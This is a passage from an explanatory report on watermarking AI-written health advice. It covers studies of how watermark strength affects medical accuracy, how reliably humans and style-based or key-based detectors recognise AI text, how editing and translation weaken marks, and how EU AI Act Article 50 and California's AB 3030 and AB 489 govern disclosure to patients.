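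Rieff and colleagues think watermarking does the most harm at the point where a model commits to one reading of the evidence. They tested this on three questions by writing the start of the model's answer. One question concerned a boy with a kidney disease that follows a streptococcal infection. A misleading opening sentence about his biopsy lowered accuracy only from 64.0% to 60.7%, because the model usually went back to his history and corrected itself. When PPL then watermarked the rest of the answer, accuracy fell to 43.5%.

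On another question, planting a helpful opening in the answer raised accuracy from 35.3% to 53.3%, and adding a green-list watermark lowered it to 38.0%. The watermark could plausibly have made the model mishandle the opening, since an early error affects every later sentence. But the published results include no watermarked answers without a planted opening, so the drop could instead reflect a general loss of accuracy.

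### Marking only the final answer

Before answering, reasoning models write a long chain of working that users usually do not see. A company can watermark both parts or only the answer. Rieff and colleagues compared the two options on four reasoning models, using the green-list scheme at three strengths.

Watermarking the whole output made the models repeat themselves. One model kept returning to a patient's calcium level after establishing that it was normal. At the highest watermark strength, total output grew by 36% to 69%, and medical terms became less precise. Qwen-3.5-27B, the best of the four models, scored 94.6% on MedQA without a watermark, 94.1% with only the answer watermarked and 77.1% with the whole output watermarked.

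Watermarking only the answer avoids most of the damage because the model has usually reached its diagnosis in the unmarked reasoning that comes first. The answer then mainly has to report that reasoning. Leaving the reasoning unmarked doesn't weaken disclosure, because the patient receives only the answer.

Watermarking only the final answer weakens detection somewhat. At the highest strength, the detector found the watermark in 92.4% of the final answers from DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter model when only the answer carried it, and in 99.7% when the whole output did. Answer-only marking also can't prevent a wrong word in the answer, such as a misspelled drug name, which would reach the patient directly.

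### An earlier study with a factuality score

Hastuti, Rajagede and colleagues (2025), in *Factuality Beyond Coherence*, had already reported that watermarks damage medical facts. They tested three medical models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on completing passages, answering health questions and summarising questions from patients. GPT-4o compared watermarked and unwatermarked outputs and scored them for coherence, relevance and factual accuracy. The researchers combined the three scores into a factuality-weighted score:

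FWS = 0.4 × (relevance + factual accuracy) + 0.2 × coherence

Relevance and factual accuracy each count twice as much as coherence in the score, so a fluent answer with wrong content scores badly. For question answering, scores ranged from 0.411 for the green-list scheme to 0.369 for EXP-edit, a relative of Aaronson's scheme. The paper gives no score for unwatermarked text, so the scores can be used to compare the schemes but not to measure how much each one lowers quality.

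The separate ratings fell by between 3% and 37%, depending on the task and scheme. They only partly support the claim that watermarking harms factual accuracy more than fluency, because on average factual accuracy fell slightly less (11.1%) than coherence (11.6%) or relevance (12.4%).

Hastuti and colleagues suspect that watermarking damages medical text by changing low-entropy tokens, which often carry the medical terms, but their own results make this doubtful. SWEET, one of the schemes they tested, leaves those tokens alone and marks only where the model has several plausible options. Yet on two of the three models, answers to health questions lost more factual accuracy under SWEET than under the ordinary green-list scheme.

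Their detection results are clearer and show how much length matters. With no false positives allowed, the detector caught 99.5% of green-list answers of about 200 tokens from Meditron-7B, their main model, but only 56.5% of its summaries, which were under 100 tokens. For MedLlama-3-8B, the strongest of the three models, it caught 62.0% of answers and 9.1% of summaries. A short portal message is closer in length to the summaries.

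Rieff and colleagues dismiss this study as unreliable, for three reasons that hold up unevenly against the paper itself:

- They object that it used instruction-tuned models, which expect a set chat format, without that format. The paper does say that the health questions went in with no further instructions. But it describes Meditron-7B as a product of continued pretraining, not instruction tuning.
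- They object that it cut outputs off at 25 tokens, too short for reliable detection. The paper describes answers and completions of about 200 tokens, so the objection could apply only to the summaries, unless the experiments differed from the description.
- They object that it had no paired unwatermarked baseline for hallucinations. This is largely right. Hastuti and colleagues counted disease terms that were missing from a human-written reference, which also penalises a model for harmless differences from the human author. They do report that hallucination rates rose by 0.6% to 3.2% compared with unwatermarked text, but not the unwatermarked rate itself.

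The third objection does not affect the GPT-4o ratings, which compared watermarked and unwatermarked text directly. The study remains modest evidence that watermarks can worsen the output of small, older models, but it is weak evidence about why this happens.

### Evidence that watermarks do no harm

The largest test found no loss of quality. Dathathri and colleagues sent a random fraction of real Gemini queries to a version of the model with SynthID-Text and an equal number to a version without it. They compared user feedback on about 20 million responses. The share of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01% and thumbs-down ratings by 0.02%. Both differences favoured the watermarked version, but neither was statistically significant.

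They also ran a smaller study in which raters compared, side by side, watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 general-interest questions. The answers came from Gemma 7B, a small open model. The raters showed no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. Automated benchmarks showed no significant difference either.

Anthropic cites both results and adds that its internal tests found no effect on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text. It published no figures or test design, so outsiders cannot tell whether the tests included medical questions. A watermark is fairly unlikely to alter facts when the model gives the words for them a high probability, since it has little effect on those word choices. The risk is greater when a right term and a wrong one are about equally probable, because the watermark can then determine which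 one appears, regardless of accuracy.

IDPC's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, from Malta's data protection authority, reports that six independent experts drafted the EU code with input from over 180 stakeholders. The code's exemption for short outputs partly reflects the view of Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, that watermarking does not make longer texts worse. Rieff and colleagues' results count against this as a general rule, because most of their models typically wrote 250 to 450 words per answer and many of those answers still got worse. Souverain assessed existing watermarks against the EU's four legal criteria, treating model quality as part of the assessment, and concluded that none yet meets all four.

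### Why the results differ

The two sides mostly tested different settings of the watermark. Gemini uses the non-distortionary version of SynthID-Text, with two candidate words per match, and Anthropic describes Claude's watermark in similar terms. Rieff and colleagues had to use five candidates per match to reach 99% detection for Phi-4-14B. Dathathri and colleagues say that using more than two reduces quality somewhat.

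Suppose a model gives the right drug name a 99% chance and a wrong one 1%. After one round with two candidates per match, the average chance of the wrong name is still 1%. With five candidates per match, it rises to 1.7%, because the wrong name has five chances to enter the match and wins whenever it has the higher score. After two rounds with five candidates, it is 2.9%. SynthID typically runs 30 rounds.

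The results for Phi-4 follow this pattern. The last column of the table gives the share of correct answers that also relied on a confident false claim:

| Candidates per match | Detection rate | Exam accuracy | Correct answers with a confident false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | – | 81.5% | about 12% |
| 2 | 48.4% | 81.2% | about 14% |
| 3 | 84.5% | 80.8% | about 14% |
| 4 | 97.2% | 80.0% | 19.1% |
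| 5 | 99.1% | 79.3% | 25.0% |

With two candidates, the closest match to the commercial setting, there is little sign of harm. Accuracy on MedQA stayed within about two points of normal for all six non-reasoning models in the main comparison. But at this setting the detector found the watermark in only 23% to 91% of answers, depending on the model. Rieff and colleagues chose 99% detection because earlier research had treated it as the level regulation would require. Companies have released watermarks that fall well short of that level, as OpenAI did with textGrain. If regulators insisted on 99%, companies might have to move towards the settings that caused the damage.

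DipMark did the least harm of the five schemes, but this result needs the same caution because DipMark never reached 99% detection on any model, making it a weaker watermark than those it was compared with. Even so, it caused a statistically significant rise in Phi-4's rate of correct answers with faulty reasoning, from 11.4% to 15.0%.

Watermarking could make the same error recur for many patients whose answers happen to use the same few words just before it, though the total number of errors need not change. This can happen because a scheme like DipMark or two-candidate SynthID preserves the model's probabilities only on average over all possible keys, and a company may use one key for a long time.

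Rieff and colleagues tested open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and they acknowledge that larger proprietary models may behave differently. The larger general-purpose models they tested were more robust, which gives some reason to expect less damage in Claude or Gemini. However, the most robust models were often also harder to watermark. With two candidates per match, the detector found SynthID in only 38% of Llama-3.1-70B's answers. A company would need a stronger watermark to reliably detect answers from such a model.

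User ratings can also miss errors that a medical audit would catch. A patient who reads that benzodiazepines keep a channel in nerve cells open for longer, when in fact they make it open more often, has no reason to press thumbs-down. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's rated answers concern health, a watermark adds a serious error to 1% of those, and one affected user in ten notices and changes a thumbs-up to a thumbs-down. The thumbs-down rate would rise by 0.005 percentage points, which is less than the difference attributed to noise in the Gemini test, so a test on 20 million responses could easily miss it.

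The evidence suggests that strong watermarks can add medical errors, especially in small models, and that the gentler commercial ones probably add few. The conclusion about commercial watermarks rests on general-purpose ratings, exam scores and two-candidate results from open models. None of these tests compared a commercial model's medical answers with its own watermark on and off.

### A test that would settle the dispute

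The decisive experiment would use a commercial model as patients use it, with the company's real watermarking key and settings. Researchers would collect answers to ordinary health questions and drafts of portal messages, half with the watermark and half without. Physicians who did not know which texts were watermarked would count errors that could change what a patient does. The exams cannot replace this experiment because each question has one correct answer and a fixed list of options. The researchers would also need to compare pairs of unwatermarked answers to measure how much the model's answers vary without the watermark.

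If 1% of unwatermarked answers contained a serious error, the test would need about 7,700 answers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1.5% among watermarked answers. Physicians could hardly read all of them closely, but a model could screen the answers first, as Gemini did for Rieff and colleagues, and physicians could then check everything it flagged and a random sample of the rest.

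Outside researchers may already be able to run this on the OpenAI models whose watermark is optional for API customers. To run it on Claude, they would need Anthropic to supply the unwatermarked answers.

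## Who can detect the mark, and how often the answer is wrong

A watermark that does no damage to medical advice still helps a patient only if someone can detect it. Most studies suggest that patients can't recognise machine-written advice just by reading it, so a watermark could be useful to them.

### Reading without a tool

*Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test* (Nov, Singh and Mann, 2023) reports an early test in which 392 US adults read ten real patient questions, each with an answer from either a clinician or ChatGPT, and were paid a bonus for telling the two apart. They correctly identified 65.5% of the chatbot's answers and 65.1% of the clinician's, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers had told them that exactly half the answers came from a chatbot, a clue that patients lack.

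Accuracy was closer to chance in several later studies. It was about 50% in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024). In *When ELIZA meets therapists*, participants recognised 56.1% of therapists' answers and 51.2% of ChatGPT's. Volunteers in *Physician vs. AI-generated messages in urology* (2024) were right 59% of the time, but they would have scored 67% by answering "urologist" every time, because two thirds of the answers came from urologists.

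Clinicians do not do much better. Kaur, Budko and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Responses to Patient Portal Messages Using Generative AI*, compared GPT's portal messages with doctors' messages. According to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, 49 health professionals correctly identified 73% of the GPT messages but only 50% of the doctors' messages, which they often suspected were machine-written too. With equal numbers of each, they were right about 61% of the time.

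Text from newer models is no easier to spot. In *Confidence without consensus?*, Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash write abstracts for 15 published urology studies. Eight urologists recognised 49.3% of the AI abstracts, and 40.0% of Claude's. Reviewers who felt confident were no more likely to be right. Research abstracts follow a fixed format, though, so they may offer fewer clues than a letter to a patient.

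In real life nobody tells patients to expect a machine, and Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) came closer to that situation in *Rethinking Pediatric Asthma Education Through Large Language Model Generation and Simplification*. They gave 519 clinicians and relatives of children with asthma five educational texts each, written either by experts or by GPT-4o, and asked about the source only at the end. Of the 344 people who read GPT-4o's texts, 25 (7.3%) identified them as machine-written, and clinicians did no better than relatives. This may reflect a habit of assuming a human author as much as an inability to tell the difference, since 80.6% of those who read the expert texts also said that a person had written them.

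Some readers have done much better. In *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions*, readers were right 83.1% of the time, although they mistook 48 of 160 AI answers for human ones. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, report that three clinicians identified at least 98.6% of GPT-3.5's answers to questions about drugs. But the chatbot made more factual errors than the physicians did, and the clinicians could compare each of its answers with a physician's answer to the same question, which a patient reading a single portal message can't do.

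Practice with language models seems to matter more than medical training. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired nine people to judge whether nonfiction articles were machine-written. The four who did not use language models for writing caught 56.7% of the machine-written articles but flagged about 52% of the human ones, so they were almost guessing. The five who often wrote with these models caught 92.7% and wrongly flagged about 4%. They recognised words that the models overuse, such as "crucial", and vaguely optimistic conclusions.

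Skill at detecting AI text can go out of date. One of the five people caught at least 86.7% of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude, but only 16.7% of those by o1-pro, a newer model. A majority vote of all five was still right on 299 of 300 articles. Patients can't hire such a panel, though a newspaper or a health website could.

### Two kinds of detector

A key-based detector uses one company's secret key to check text for that company's watermark. Anthropic treats a positive result as a sign that Claude may have processed the text. The detector cannot recognise text from another company's model, even if that text has its own watermark.

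A style-based detector, such as Pangram or GPTZero, works without a key. It checks for features common in machine prose, such as stock phrases, predictable wording and sentences of similar length. It can therefore catch text that carries no watermark, without the cooperation of the company behind the model.

A key-based detector wrongly flags human writing when a person happens to choose enough of the words that the key favours. The company can make this rare by raising the threshold, and the writer's fluency in English should make little difference. A style-based detector wrongly flags people who write the way a model does, so its mistakes can fall on the same people repeatedly.

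Published error rates for commercial watermarks are scarce. OpenAI has given detection rates at a target of 1% false positives, but in August Stan (2026) noted in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that Anthropic had published neither a false positive rate nor a rate of missed marks.

Researchers have tested style-based detectors much more widely. Russell and colleagues ran several on the same 300 articles that their readers had judged. The last column of the table covers 30 articles that o1-pro wrote with instructions to sound human:

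| Judge | AI articles caught | Human articles wrongly flagged | "Humanised" AI articles caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five experienced readers, by majority | 99.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Pangram | 98.0% | 2.0% | 90.0% |
| GPTZero | 85.3% | 0.7% | 46.7% |
| Binoculars, an open-source tool | 66.7% | 1.3% | 6.7% |

The human articles came from professional American publications, which is a favourable case for detectors. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested detectors on academic papers by non-native English writers, all written before ChatGPT. Some detectors wrongly flagged less than 1% of the papers and others nearly 100%. The worst detectors relied on how predictable each word was, and non-native academic writing can be predictable enough to look machine-made.

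Doctors who write in a second language could face the same suspicion. So could anyone who writes standard medical advice, because phrases such as "take with food" are predictable whoever writes them.

The false positive rate also depends on how strictly someone sets the detector. In *Who Writes What* (2025), the free tool Fast-DetectGPT wrongly flagged 47.3% of human texts at a lenient threshold and 1.7% at a strict one. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero and Pangram rarely labeled essays from before ChatGPT as "AI". Also counting "mixed" labels and less confident verdicts raised the false positive rate about tenfold.

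Researchers also disagree about what should count as AI text. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) reports that even Pangram, whose makers trained it to avoid false positives, has a high rate of them under some definitions.

Requiring two detectors to agree can reduce false flags. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran an open version of Pangram and a version of Binoculars on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022. Both tools wrongly flagged the same 5,278 pages (0.3%), close to the 5,422 expected if their mistakes were unrelated. If the tools had equal error rates, that expected number implies that each wrongly flagged about 5.5% of the pages. But requiring agreement also means that AI text goes undetected whenever either tool misses it.

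### Who may use the detectors

Anyone can paste a message into a style-based detector, and Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* reports that the newsletter platform Substack has built Pangram's detector into its site. Far fewer people can use the watermark detectors.

Anthropic offers its text detector in a private preview to organisations such as regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational bodies and EU civil society groups. Some businesses can also use it to check their own Claude output. OpenAI decides case by case on applications from researchers and expert organisations, Rijo reports. Google keeps SynthID verification inside its own products, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code*.

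The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* allows these limits. According to the law firm PLMJ, companies that sign it must give users a detection tool, generally free, and present its results in a way they can understand. But the code restricts less reliable methods, including watermark detection in free-form text, to specialists.

Patients can use Anthropic's free public checker to verify the signed credentials in files that Claude made. If the man's clinic sent him an image or document with such a credential, he could check it himself. If his sister pasted the same words into a message, the credential would be lost, and he would need the detector that he is not allowed to use.

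Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, calls this pattern "Machine-Only Transparency". A company can comply fully with the marking rule while the person who receives the content learns nothing from the mark. Many watermarks build on Scott Aaronson's 2022 scheme. Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, reports that Aaronson was "gratified" to see the law pass but "disappointed" that the public has no effective detection tools.

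OpenAI says it keeps its detector off the public web because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". Another reason to keep it private is that people trying to remove the mark could use the detector to test whether they had succeeded. Alex Cui, a co-founder of GPTZero, makes this point in Search Engine Journal's report, but grants that public detection would also let people check content. GPTZero sells a rival kind of detector, so Cui has a commercial interest in the question.

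OpenAI's worry about missed marks is well founded for health messages, because many are short. But if the detector stays private, patients who want to check a message are left with style-based tools, which can be wrong more often and against the same writers. To use one, a patient must also give a private medical message to another company.

Even with wider access to detectors, people would need to know which one to use. T. J. Thomson, a researcher at RMIT University, told Information Age that watermark detection is more reliable than style-based detection for a particular model, but that each company's tool recognises only that company's patterns. In *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, Hof (2026) imagines a hundred companies running the same open model, each with its own key. Someone who found a suspicious post would have to check it with all hundred companies.

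Puccetti proposes a central verifier run by a trusted authority. A user would submit a text once, and the verifier would check it for signed metadata. If it found none, it would send the text to each participating company's detector. According to the law firm Freshfields, the code requires companies to make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, for example by sharing a detection service or embedding a readable signpost in the content that identifies the right detector.

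Asking many detectors about one text raises the chance that at least one will wrongly flag it as machine-written. If each detector wrongly flags 1% of human texts, independently of the others, ten detectors together would flag 9.6% of human texts, and a hundred would flag 63%. A central verifier would therefore need much stricter thresholds, which would make each detector miss more real marks. A signpost avoids this by sending the text to a single detector, but only if the signpost survives copying.

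### How a mark weakens

Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work* explains that light editing leaves some of the original word choices in place, while a full rewrite replaces them. Jonas Geiping, who helped develop the green-list scheme, told Search Engine Journal that paraphrasing can remove a watermark but does not always. Light editing is not enough to remove the watermark from a long document.

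Moderate editing can still make the mark much harder to detect. Rijo reports that OpenAI's detection rate fell to 17% after someone changed a quarter of the words. SynthID-Text shows how this can happen, although OpenAI uses a different scheme. SynthID-Text scores each token using the four before it, so changing one token spoils the evidence at five positions. If an editor replaced a quarter of the tokens at random, the probability that a token and its four predecessors all stayed the same would be 0.75⁵, or 24%. Real edits often come in clusters, which would leave more of the mark intact.

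Translation can make a watermark harder to detect because it replaces nearly all the words. According to Every, Google acknowledges that translation can greatly reduce SynthID-Text's confidence. A 2024 study found that detection of three other watermarks was sometimes little better than guessing after translation. If Claude wrote an answer in English and a relative translated it by hand into Turkish, the translation would probably pass as unmarked.

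Short texts contain too little evidence of a watermark even before anyone edits them, as Hastuti and colleagues found with medical summaries. Some text has no watermark at all, because people who run downloaded models can leave it out.

### When a doctor's own advice carries a mark

Suppose a Brazilian doctor in Dublin writes a letter to a patient and asks Claude to improve the English. If Claude corrects only a few commas, the watermark will probably be too weak to detect, but if it rewrites most of the sentences or translates the letter, a detector may find a watermark even though the advice is the doctor's own. Anthropic accepts that the watermark cannot show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it.

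Stan points out that the AI Act exempts this kind of proofreading from its marking rule, but that Claude can mark the text anyway. The people most likely to be caught are honest users who see no reason to hide that they had their grammar corrected.

*Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms* (Cheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem with style-based detectors on healthcare texts. The researchers had GPT-4o edit or rewrite the introductions of 30 articles on medical simulation training, all from before ChatGPT, to different degrees. Three free detectors then estimated how much of each text was AI-generated.

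ZeroGPT's average estimate was 6.5% for the originals, 20.2% after GPT-4o was asked only to check spelling and punctuation, and 43.1% after heavier editing. It rose to 89.9% when GPT-4o wrote the text from bullet points summarising the original, and was only slightly higher, at 92.5%, when GPT-4o had just the article's title. A detector like this could not distinguish a letter for which a doctor supplied every point from one for which the doctor supplied only the subject line.

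The detectors also gave different results. Grammarly's tool rated the texts written from a title alone as only 50.0% AI. The researchers had dropped GPTZero after a small pilot because it often labelled human writing as AI, although it rarely did so with the admissions essays. A low error rate on one kind of writing may not carry over to another, and patient messages differ from both articles and essays.

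### What a result tells the reader

People can misread even a good detector's results if they don't consider how many texts are AI-written and how many of those are watermarked. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 health texts, 200 are AI-written, and 100 of those carry a watermark. The detector finds 90% of the watermarked texts and wrongly flags 1% of the unmarked texts.

The detector flags 90 of the 100 marked texts. It also mistakenly flags one of the 100 unmarked AI texts and eight of the 800 human ones. Of these 99 flagged texts, 91 are AI-written, so a flag is right about 92% of the time. Of the 901 texts without a flag, 109 are AI-written, including ten whose mark the detector missed and 99 that had no mark. A text without a flag therefore has a 12% chance of being AI-written.

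The next table changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Chance that a flagged text is AI-written | Chance that an unflagged text is AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 92% | 12% |
| All AI texts are marked | 96% | 2% |
| Editing cuts detection to 17% | 69% | 19% |
| The detector wrongly flags 5% | 70% | 12% |
| Only 5% of the texts are AI-written | 71% | 3% |

More false positives make a flag less trustworthy but hardly change the chance that an unflagged text is AI-written. That chance depends much more on what share of AI texts carry a mark. In the third row, the detector barely helps with unflagged texts, lowering the chance only from 20% to 19%.

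A patient may also read too much into a flag. The eight human texts in the example were flagged purely by chance, and the calculation leaves out letters like the Brazilian doctor's, where the detector correctly finds a mark on advice that a person gave. If such letters are common, fewer than 92% of flagged texts contain a machine's advice.

### When "no mark found" sounds like "a person wrote this"

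Anthropic warns that a missing mark does not show that a text is free of AI. Readers may still assume it does, especially once they are used to seeing machine-written text flagged. In the example, someone who took every unflagged text for human writing would misjudge one in eight of them.

The mistake is worse if the unmarked AI texts are also the least reliable ones. Thomson suspects that people with technical knowledge who want to hide their use of AI will edit the text or choose a model without a watermark. A website that mass-produces articles about false cancer cures has a reason to hide its use of AI, while a careful clinic that uses a mainstream chatbot may not. Readers who trust unflagged texts more would then give the website extra credit and the clinic less.

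Better wording could prevent some misreadings of detector results. OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark. That wording is accurate, but a worried patient could easily take "none found" to mean that AI didn't write the advice. A clearer result would add that text from other companies' models, edited text and short messages often carry no detectable mark.

For some messages, the detector's result isn't useful however it is worded. The portal message the man received about his liver is too short for the EU code to require a watermark. If it has no watermark, a detector with a 1% false positive rate will report "no mark found" 99% of the time, whether his doctor or a language model wrote it.

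## When the law requires readers to be told

When a detector can't help, as with the message about the man's liver, the clinic could tell him that AI wrote it. Whether the law requires this depends on where he lives and whether a clinician read the draft before the clinic sent it.

In the European Union, the rules are in Article 50 of the AI Act. Some of its duties fall on providers and others on deployers, the organisations that use an AI system professionally. OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT, and a health website that publishes articles written with ChatGPT is a deployer. Three of the duties matter most for health advice:

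- Under Article 50(1), a provider must design any system that talks to people so that they know it is a machine.
- Under Article 50(2), a provider must put a machine-readable mark in what its system generates and make the mark detectable.
- Under Article 50(4), a deployer that publishes text to inform the public on a matter of public interest must disclose that AI generated or altered it.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, explain how the Commission interprets these duties under the EU AI Act. The Commission wants people to make informed decisions, avoid over-reliance and adjust their trust to what they are dealing with. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

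### Telling people they are talking to a machine

The woman with the tight chest already knows that she is using a chatbot. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 50*, does not require disclosure where this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". But the Commission accepts this exception only where the average user would have almost no doubt, and rules it out for systems open to a public that includes children, older people or people with disabilities, who may find it less obvious. A general chatbot therefore still has to identify itself to her.

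The exception does cover tools that support diagnosis and suggest treatments, if only properly trained health professionals use them. A doctor using such a tool knows it is AI, but the patient may not. If the doctor passes on the tool's suggestion, Article 50(1) does not require anyone to tell the patient where it came from.

One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough, but providers will probably have to repeat it periodically when a chatbot gives health advice, because the European Commission counts such advice among the contexts with a higher risk of misleading users. The Commission does not say how often to repeat the notice, and it warns of "banner blindness", in which people stop noticing a message they see all the time. A chatbot must also identify itself whenever a user asks what it is or seems confused about it.

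A line in the terms and conditions, a general remark that a website uses AI, or a vague word such as "assistant" does not satisfy Article 50(1) on its own. Watermarking every answer is not enough either, because users cannot perceive hidden marks during the conversation.

### Marks for software and labels for readers

Article 50(2) is the reason for the new watermarks in Claude and ChatGPT. It requires marking and detection to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", which gives companies some leeway when text is short or factual.

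Providers must also make a means of detection available to people who may come across the content, but Article 50(2) does not require them to show readers a notice. The Act requires people to receive the information by their first exposure to the content. For hidden marks, the European Commission interprets this as the moment when someone decides to check a text and opens the detector. Readers who never think to check therefore don't receive the information from the mark, and most of those who do think to check still have no access to the watermark detectors.

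The Act's exemption for proofreading also covers translation, which the Commission lists as an example of light editing. Summaries are not exempt, so an AI summary of a patient's discharge letter would need a mark, but an AI translation of the same letter would not. A mistranslated dose could do as much harm as an error in the summary.

Only Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act requires a visible label on text whose readers did not interact with the AI. It applies to published text on matters of public interest. Text counts as published if it is open to a fairly large and indefinite number of unrelated readers. The European Commission counts public health among these matters and gives the example of a lifestyle website's article comparing how various diets affect a particular disease in middle-aged women. If AI altered parts of that article and nobody reviewed it, the website must label it. Readers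 must be able to notice the label without a tool, so a watermark does not count.

Advertisements and product descriptions usually need no label, but the Commission limits this exception to those that make no claims about health. A company selling supplements as a treatment for joint pain probably could not rely on it.

The lifestyle website can avoid the label if a person reviews the article and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Under the European Commission's standard, the reviewer must have relevant knowledge, examine the substance of the text and at least check its facts. A spelling correction, a quick approval or a check by another AI system is not enough. A dietitian might be a suitable reviewer for the diet article, though the Commission does not name a profession. The exemption lapses if someone uses AI to rework the substance after the editor has approved it. The website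 should also publish contact details for whoever holds editorial responsibility.

### Dates, fines and the voluntary code

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), gave generative systems already on the market until 2 December to comply with Article 50(2). The extension covered only marking and detection, so chatbots still had to identify themselves from August.

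Publishers do not have to label AI-written health articles that they published before 2 August. If they publish an older AI draft after that date, it needs a label unless the review exemption applies.

The fine for a breach can be up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a publisher with a turnover of €4 million would risk at most €120,000. National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the rules, and anyone who suspects a breach can complain to them. The Commission's AI Office is responsible where one company supplies both the model and the system built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

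The voluntary code of practice adds no legal duties. According to Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), the Commission judged the code adequate on 8 July, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, endorsed that view the next day. Signatories can now use the code to show that they comply with Articles 50(2) and 50(4), and authorities will mainly check whether they follow it. Other companies must show compliance another way and can expect more requests for information.

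By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed, according to the European Commission (2026). The section for providers has 103 signatories, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The section for deployers, which deals with labels on published text, has 219. Many of these are advertising agencies and news sites, and none is obviously a hospital.

*European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026) explains that deployers who sign the code commit to having a policy for human review before publication. They can also use an EU icon as a label. But the code does not cover Article 50(1), so it gives no guidance on how often a health chatbot should remind people that it is a machine.

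### California's rules for clinics and chatbots

California has a narrower law that fits the man's situation more closely. The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health. Each such message must include a disclaimer that generative AI produced it and clear instructions for contacting a human. The law took effect on 1 January 2025, as BCLP's *California Turns to the Use of AI in Healthcare* notes. Where the disclaimer goes depends on the medium:

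| Medium | Position of the disclaimer |
|---|---|
| Letters, emails and other occasional messages | Prominently at the beginning |
| Continuous online chat | Prominently throughout |
| Audio | Spoken at the start and the end |
| Video | Prominently throughout |

The law does not cover messages about appointments and bills. Other AI-generated messages need the disclaimer every time, even if the patient has already received an AI message from the same clinic, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers* (2024).

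Article 50 has no equivalent to the requirement to tell patients how to contact a human. Wang, in *FPF Analysis of New Requirements for Generative AI Use by Healthcare Entities*, expects that requirement to help patients avoid "doom loops", in which an automated system keeps sending them back to itself. The man might find a nurse's phone number more useful than the disclaimer, because the nurse could look at his earlier results.

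These disclosure requirements do not apply if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2024) describes an alternative that legislators considered, under which a reviewed message would have carried a notice that generative AI wrote it and a human reviewed it. The analysis also records an amendment exempting reviewed written messages, and the final law contains only the exemption.

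Another California law, AB 489, covers the companies behind chatbots and health websites, which AB 3030 does not. In force since 1 January 2026, it applies to companies that develop or deploy AI systems. It bars them from using titles or phrases, in advertising or in the product, that imply a licensed human professional is giving the advice. A chatbot that introduced itself as "Dr. Anna, MD" would break this law. Each use of a banned term is a separate violation, and the state boards that license health professionals can take action.

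AB 489 builds on the older principle that only a licensed natural person may practise medicine in California. AI therefore may not represent itself as a physician, as the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) explains. The board asks consumers to report any person or AI system that impersonates a health care provider. But AB 489 does not require a notice of origin. A website can publish an article about liver disease without disclosing that a machine wrote it, provided it does not suggest that a doctor did.

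### Five situations under EU and California law

The table applies Article 50, AB 3030 and AB 489 to five ways in which AI-written advice can reach someone:

| Situation | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| The woman asks a public chatbot about her chest | The company must tell her that it is a machine, probably more than once, and mark the answer | No notice, but the chatbot may not pose as a licensed professional |
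| An AI system answers the man through the portal and nobody reviews the message | The system must identify itself as AI | The clinic must put a disclaimer at the top and explain how to reach a human |
| His doctor reviews the AI draft and sends it | No visible notice | No visible notice |
| A health website publishes an unreviewed AI article | The website must label it | No visible notice |
| The man's sister forwards him a chatbot's answer | No visible notice | No visible notice |

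EU law gives the woman the most notice, although she needs it least. California's AB 3030 does not require any notice for her, because the chatbot's company is not a clinic. SB 243, a separate California law on companion chatbots, requires a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, but it would seldom help someone who deliberately opened an AI app.

How EU law treats the unreviewed portal message depends on who sends it. If the AI system itself writes to the patient, Article 50(1) applies, and the company that supplies the system must build in the notice. The European Commission's example is an email from an AI agent with an AI label at the top.

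Suppose a receptionist copies an answer from an ordinary chatbot into the portal. Only the receptionist has used the chatbot, and a private message is not published text. Article 50 therefore seems to require no notice to the patient, even if nobody with medical training has read the answer, but California law would require the disclaimer.

Many clinics may fall between these two cases because their software drafts replies for staff to approve. The Commission says the mere possibility of human review must not be used to get around Article 50(1). It exempts AI replies only if humans have "properly reviewed and sent" them. If a nurse presses "send" without reading the draft, the patient should probably get a notice.

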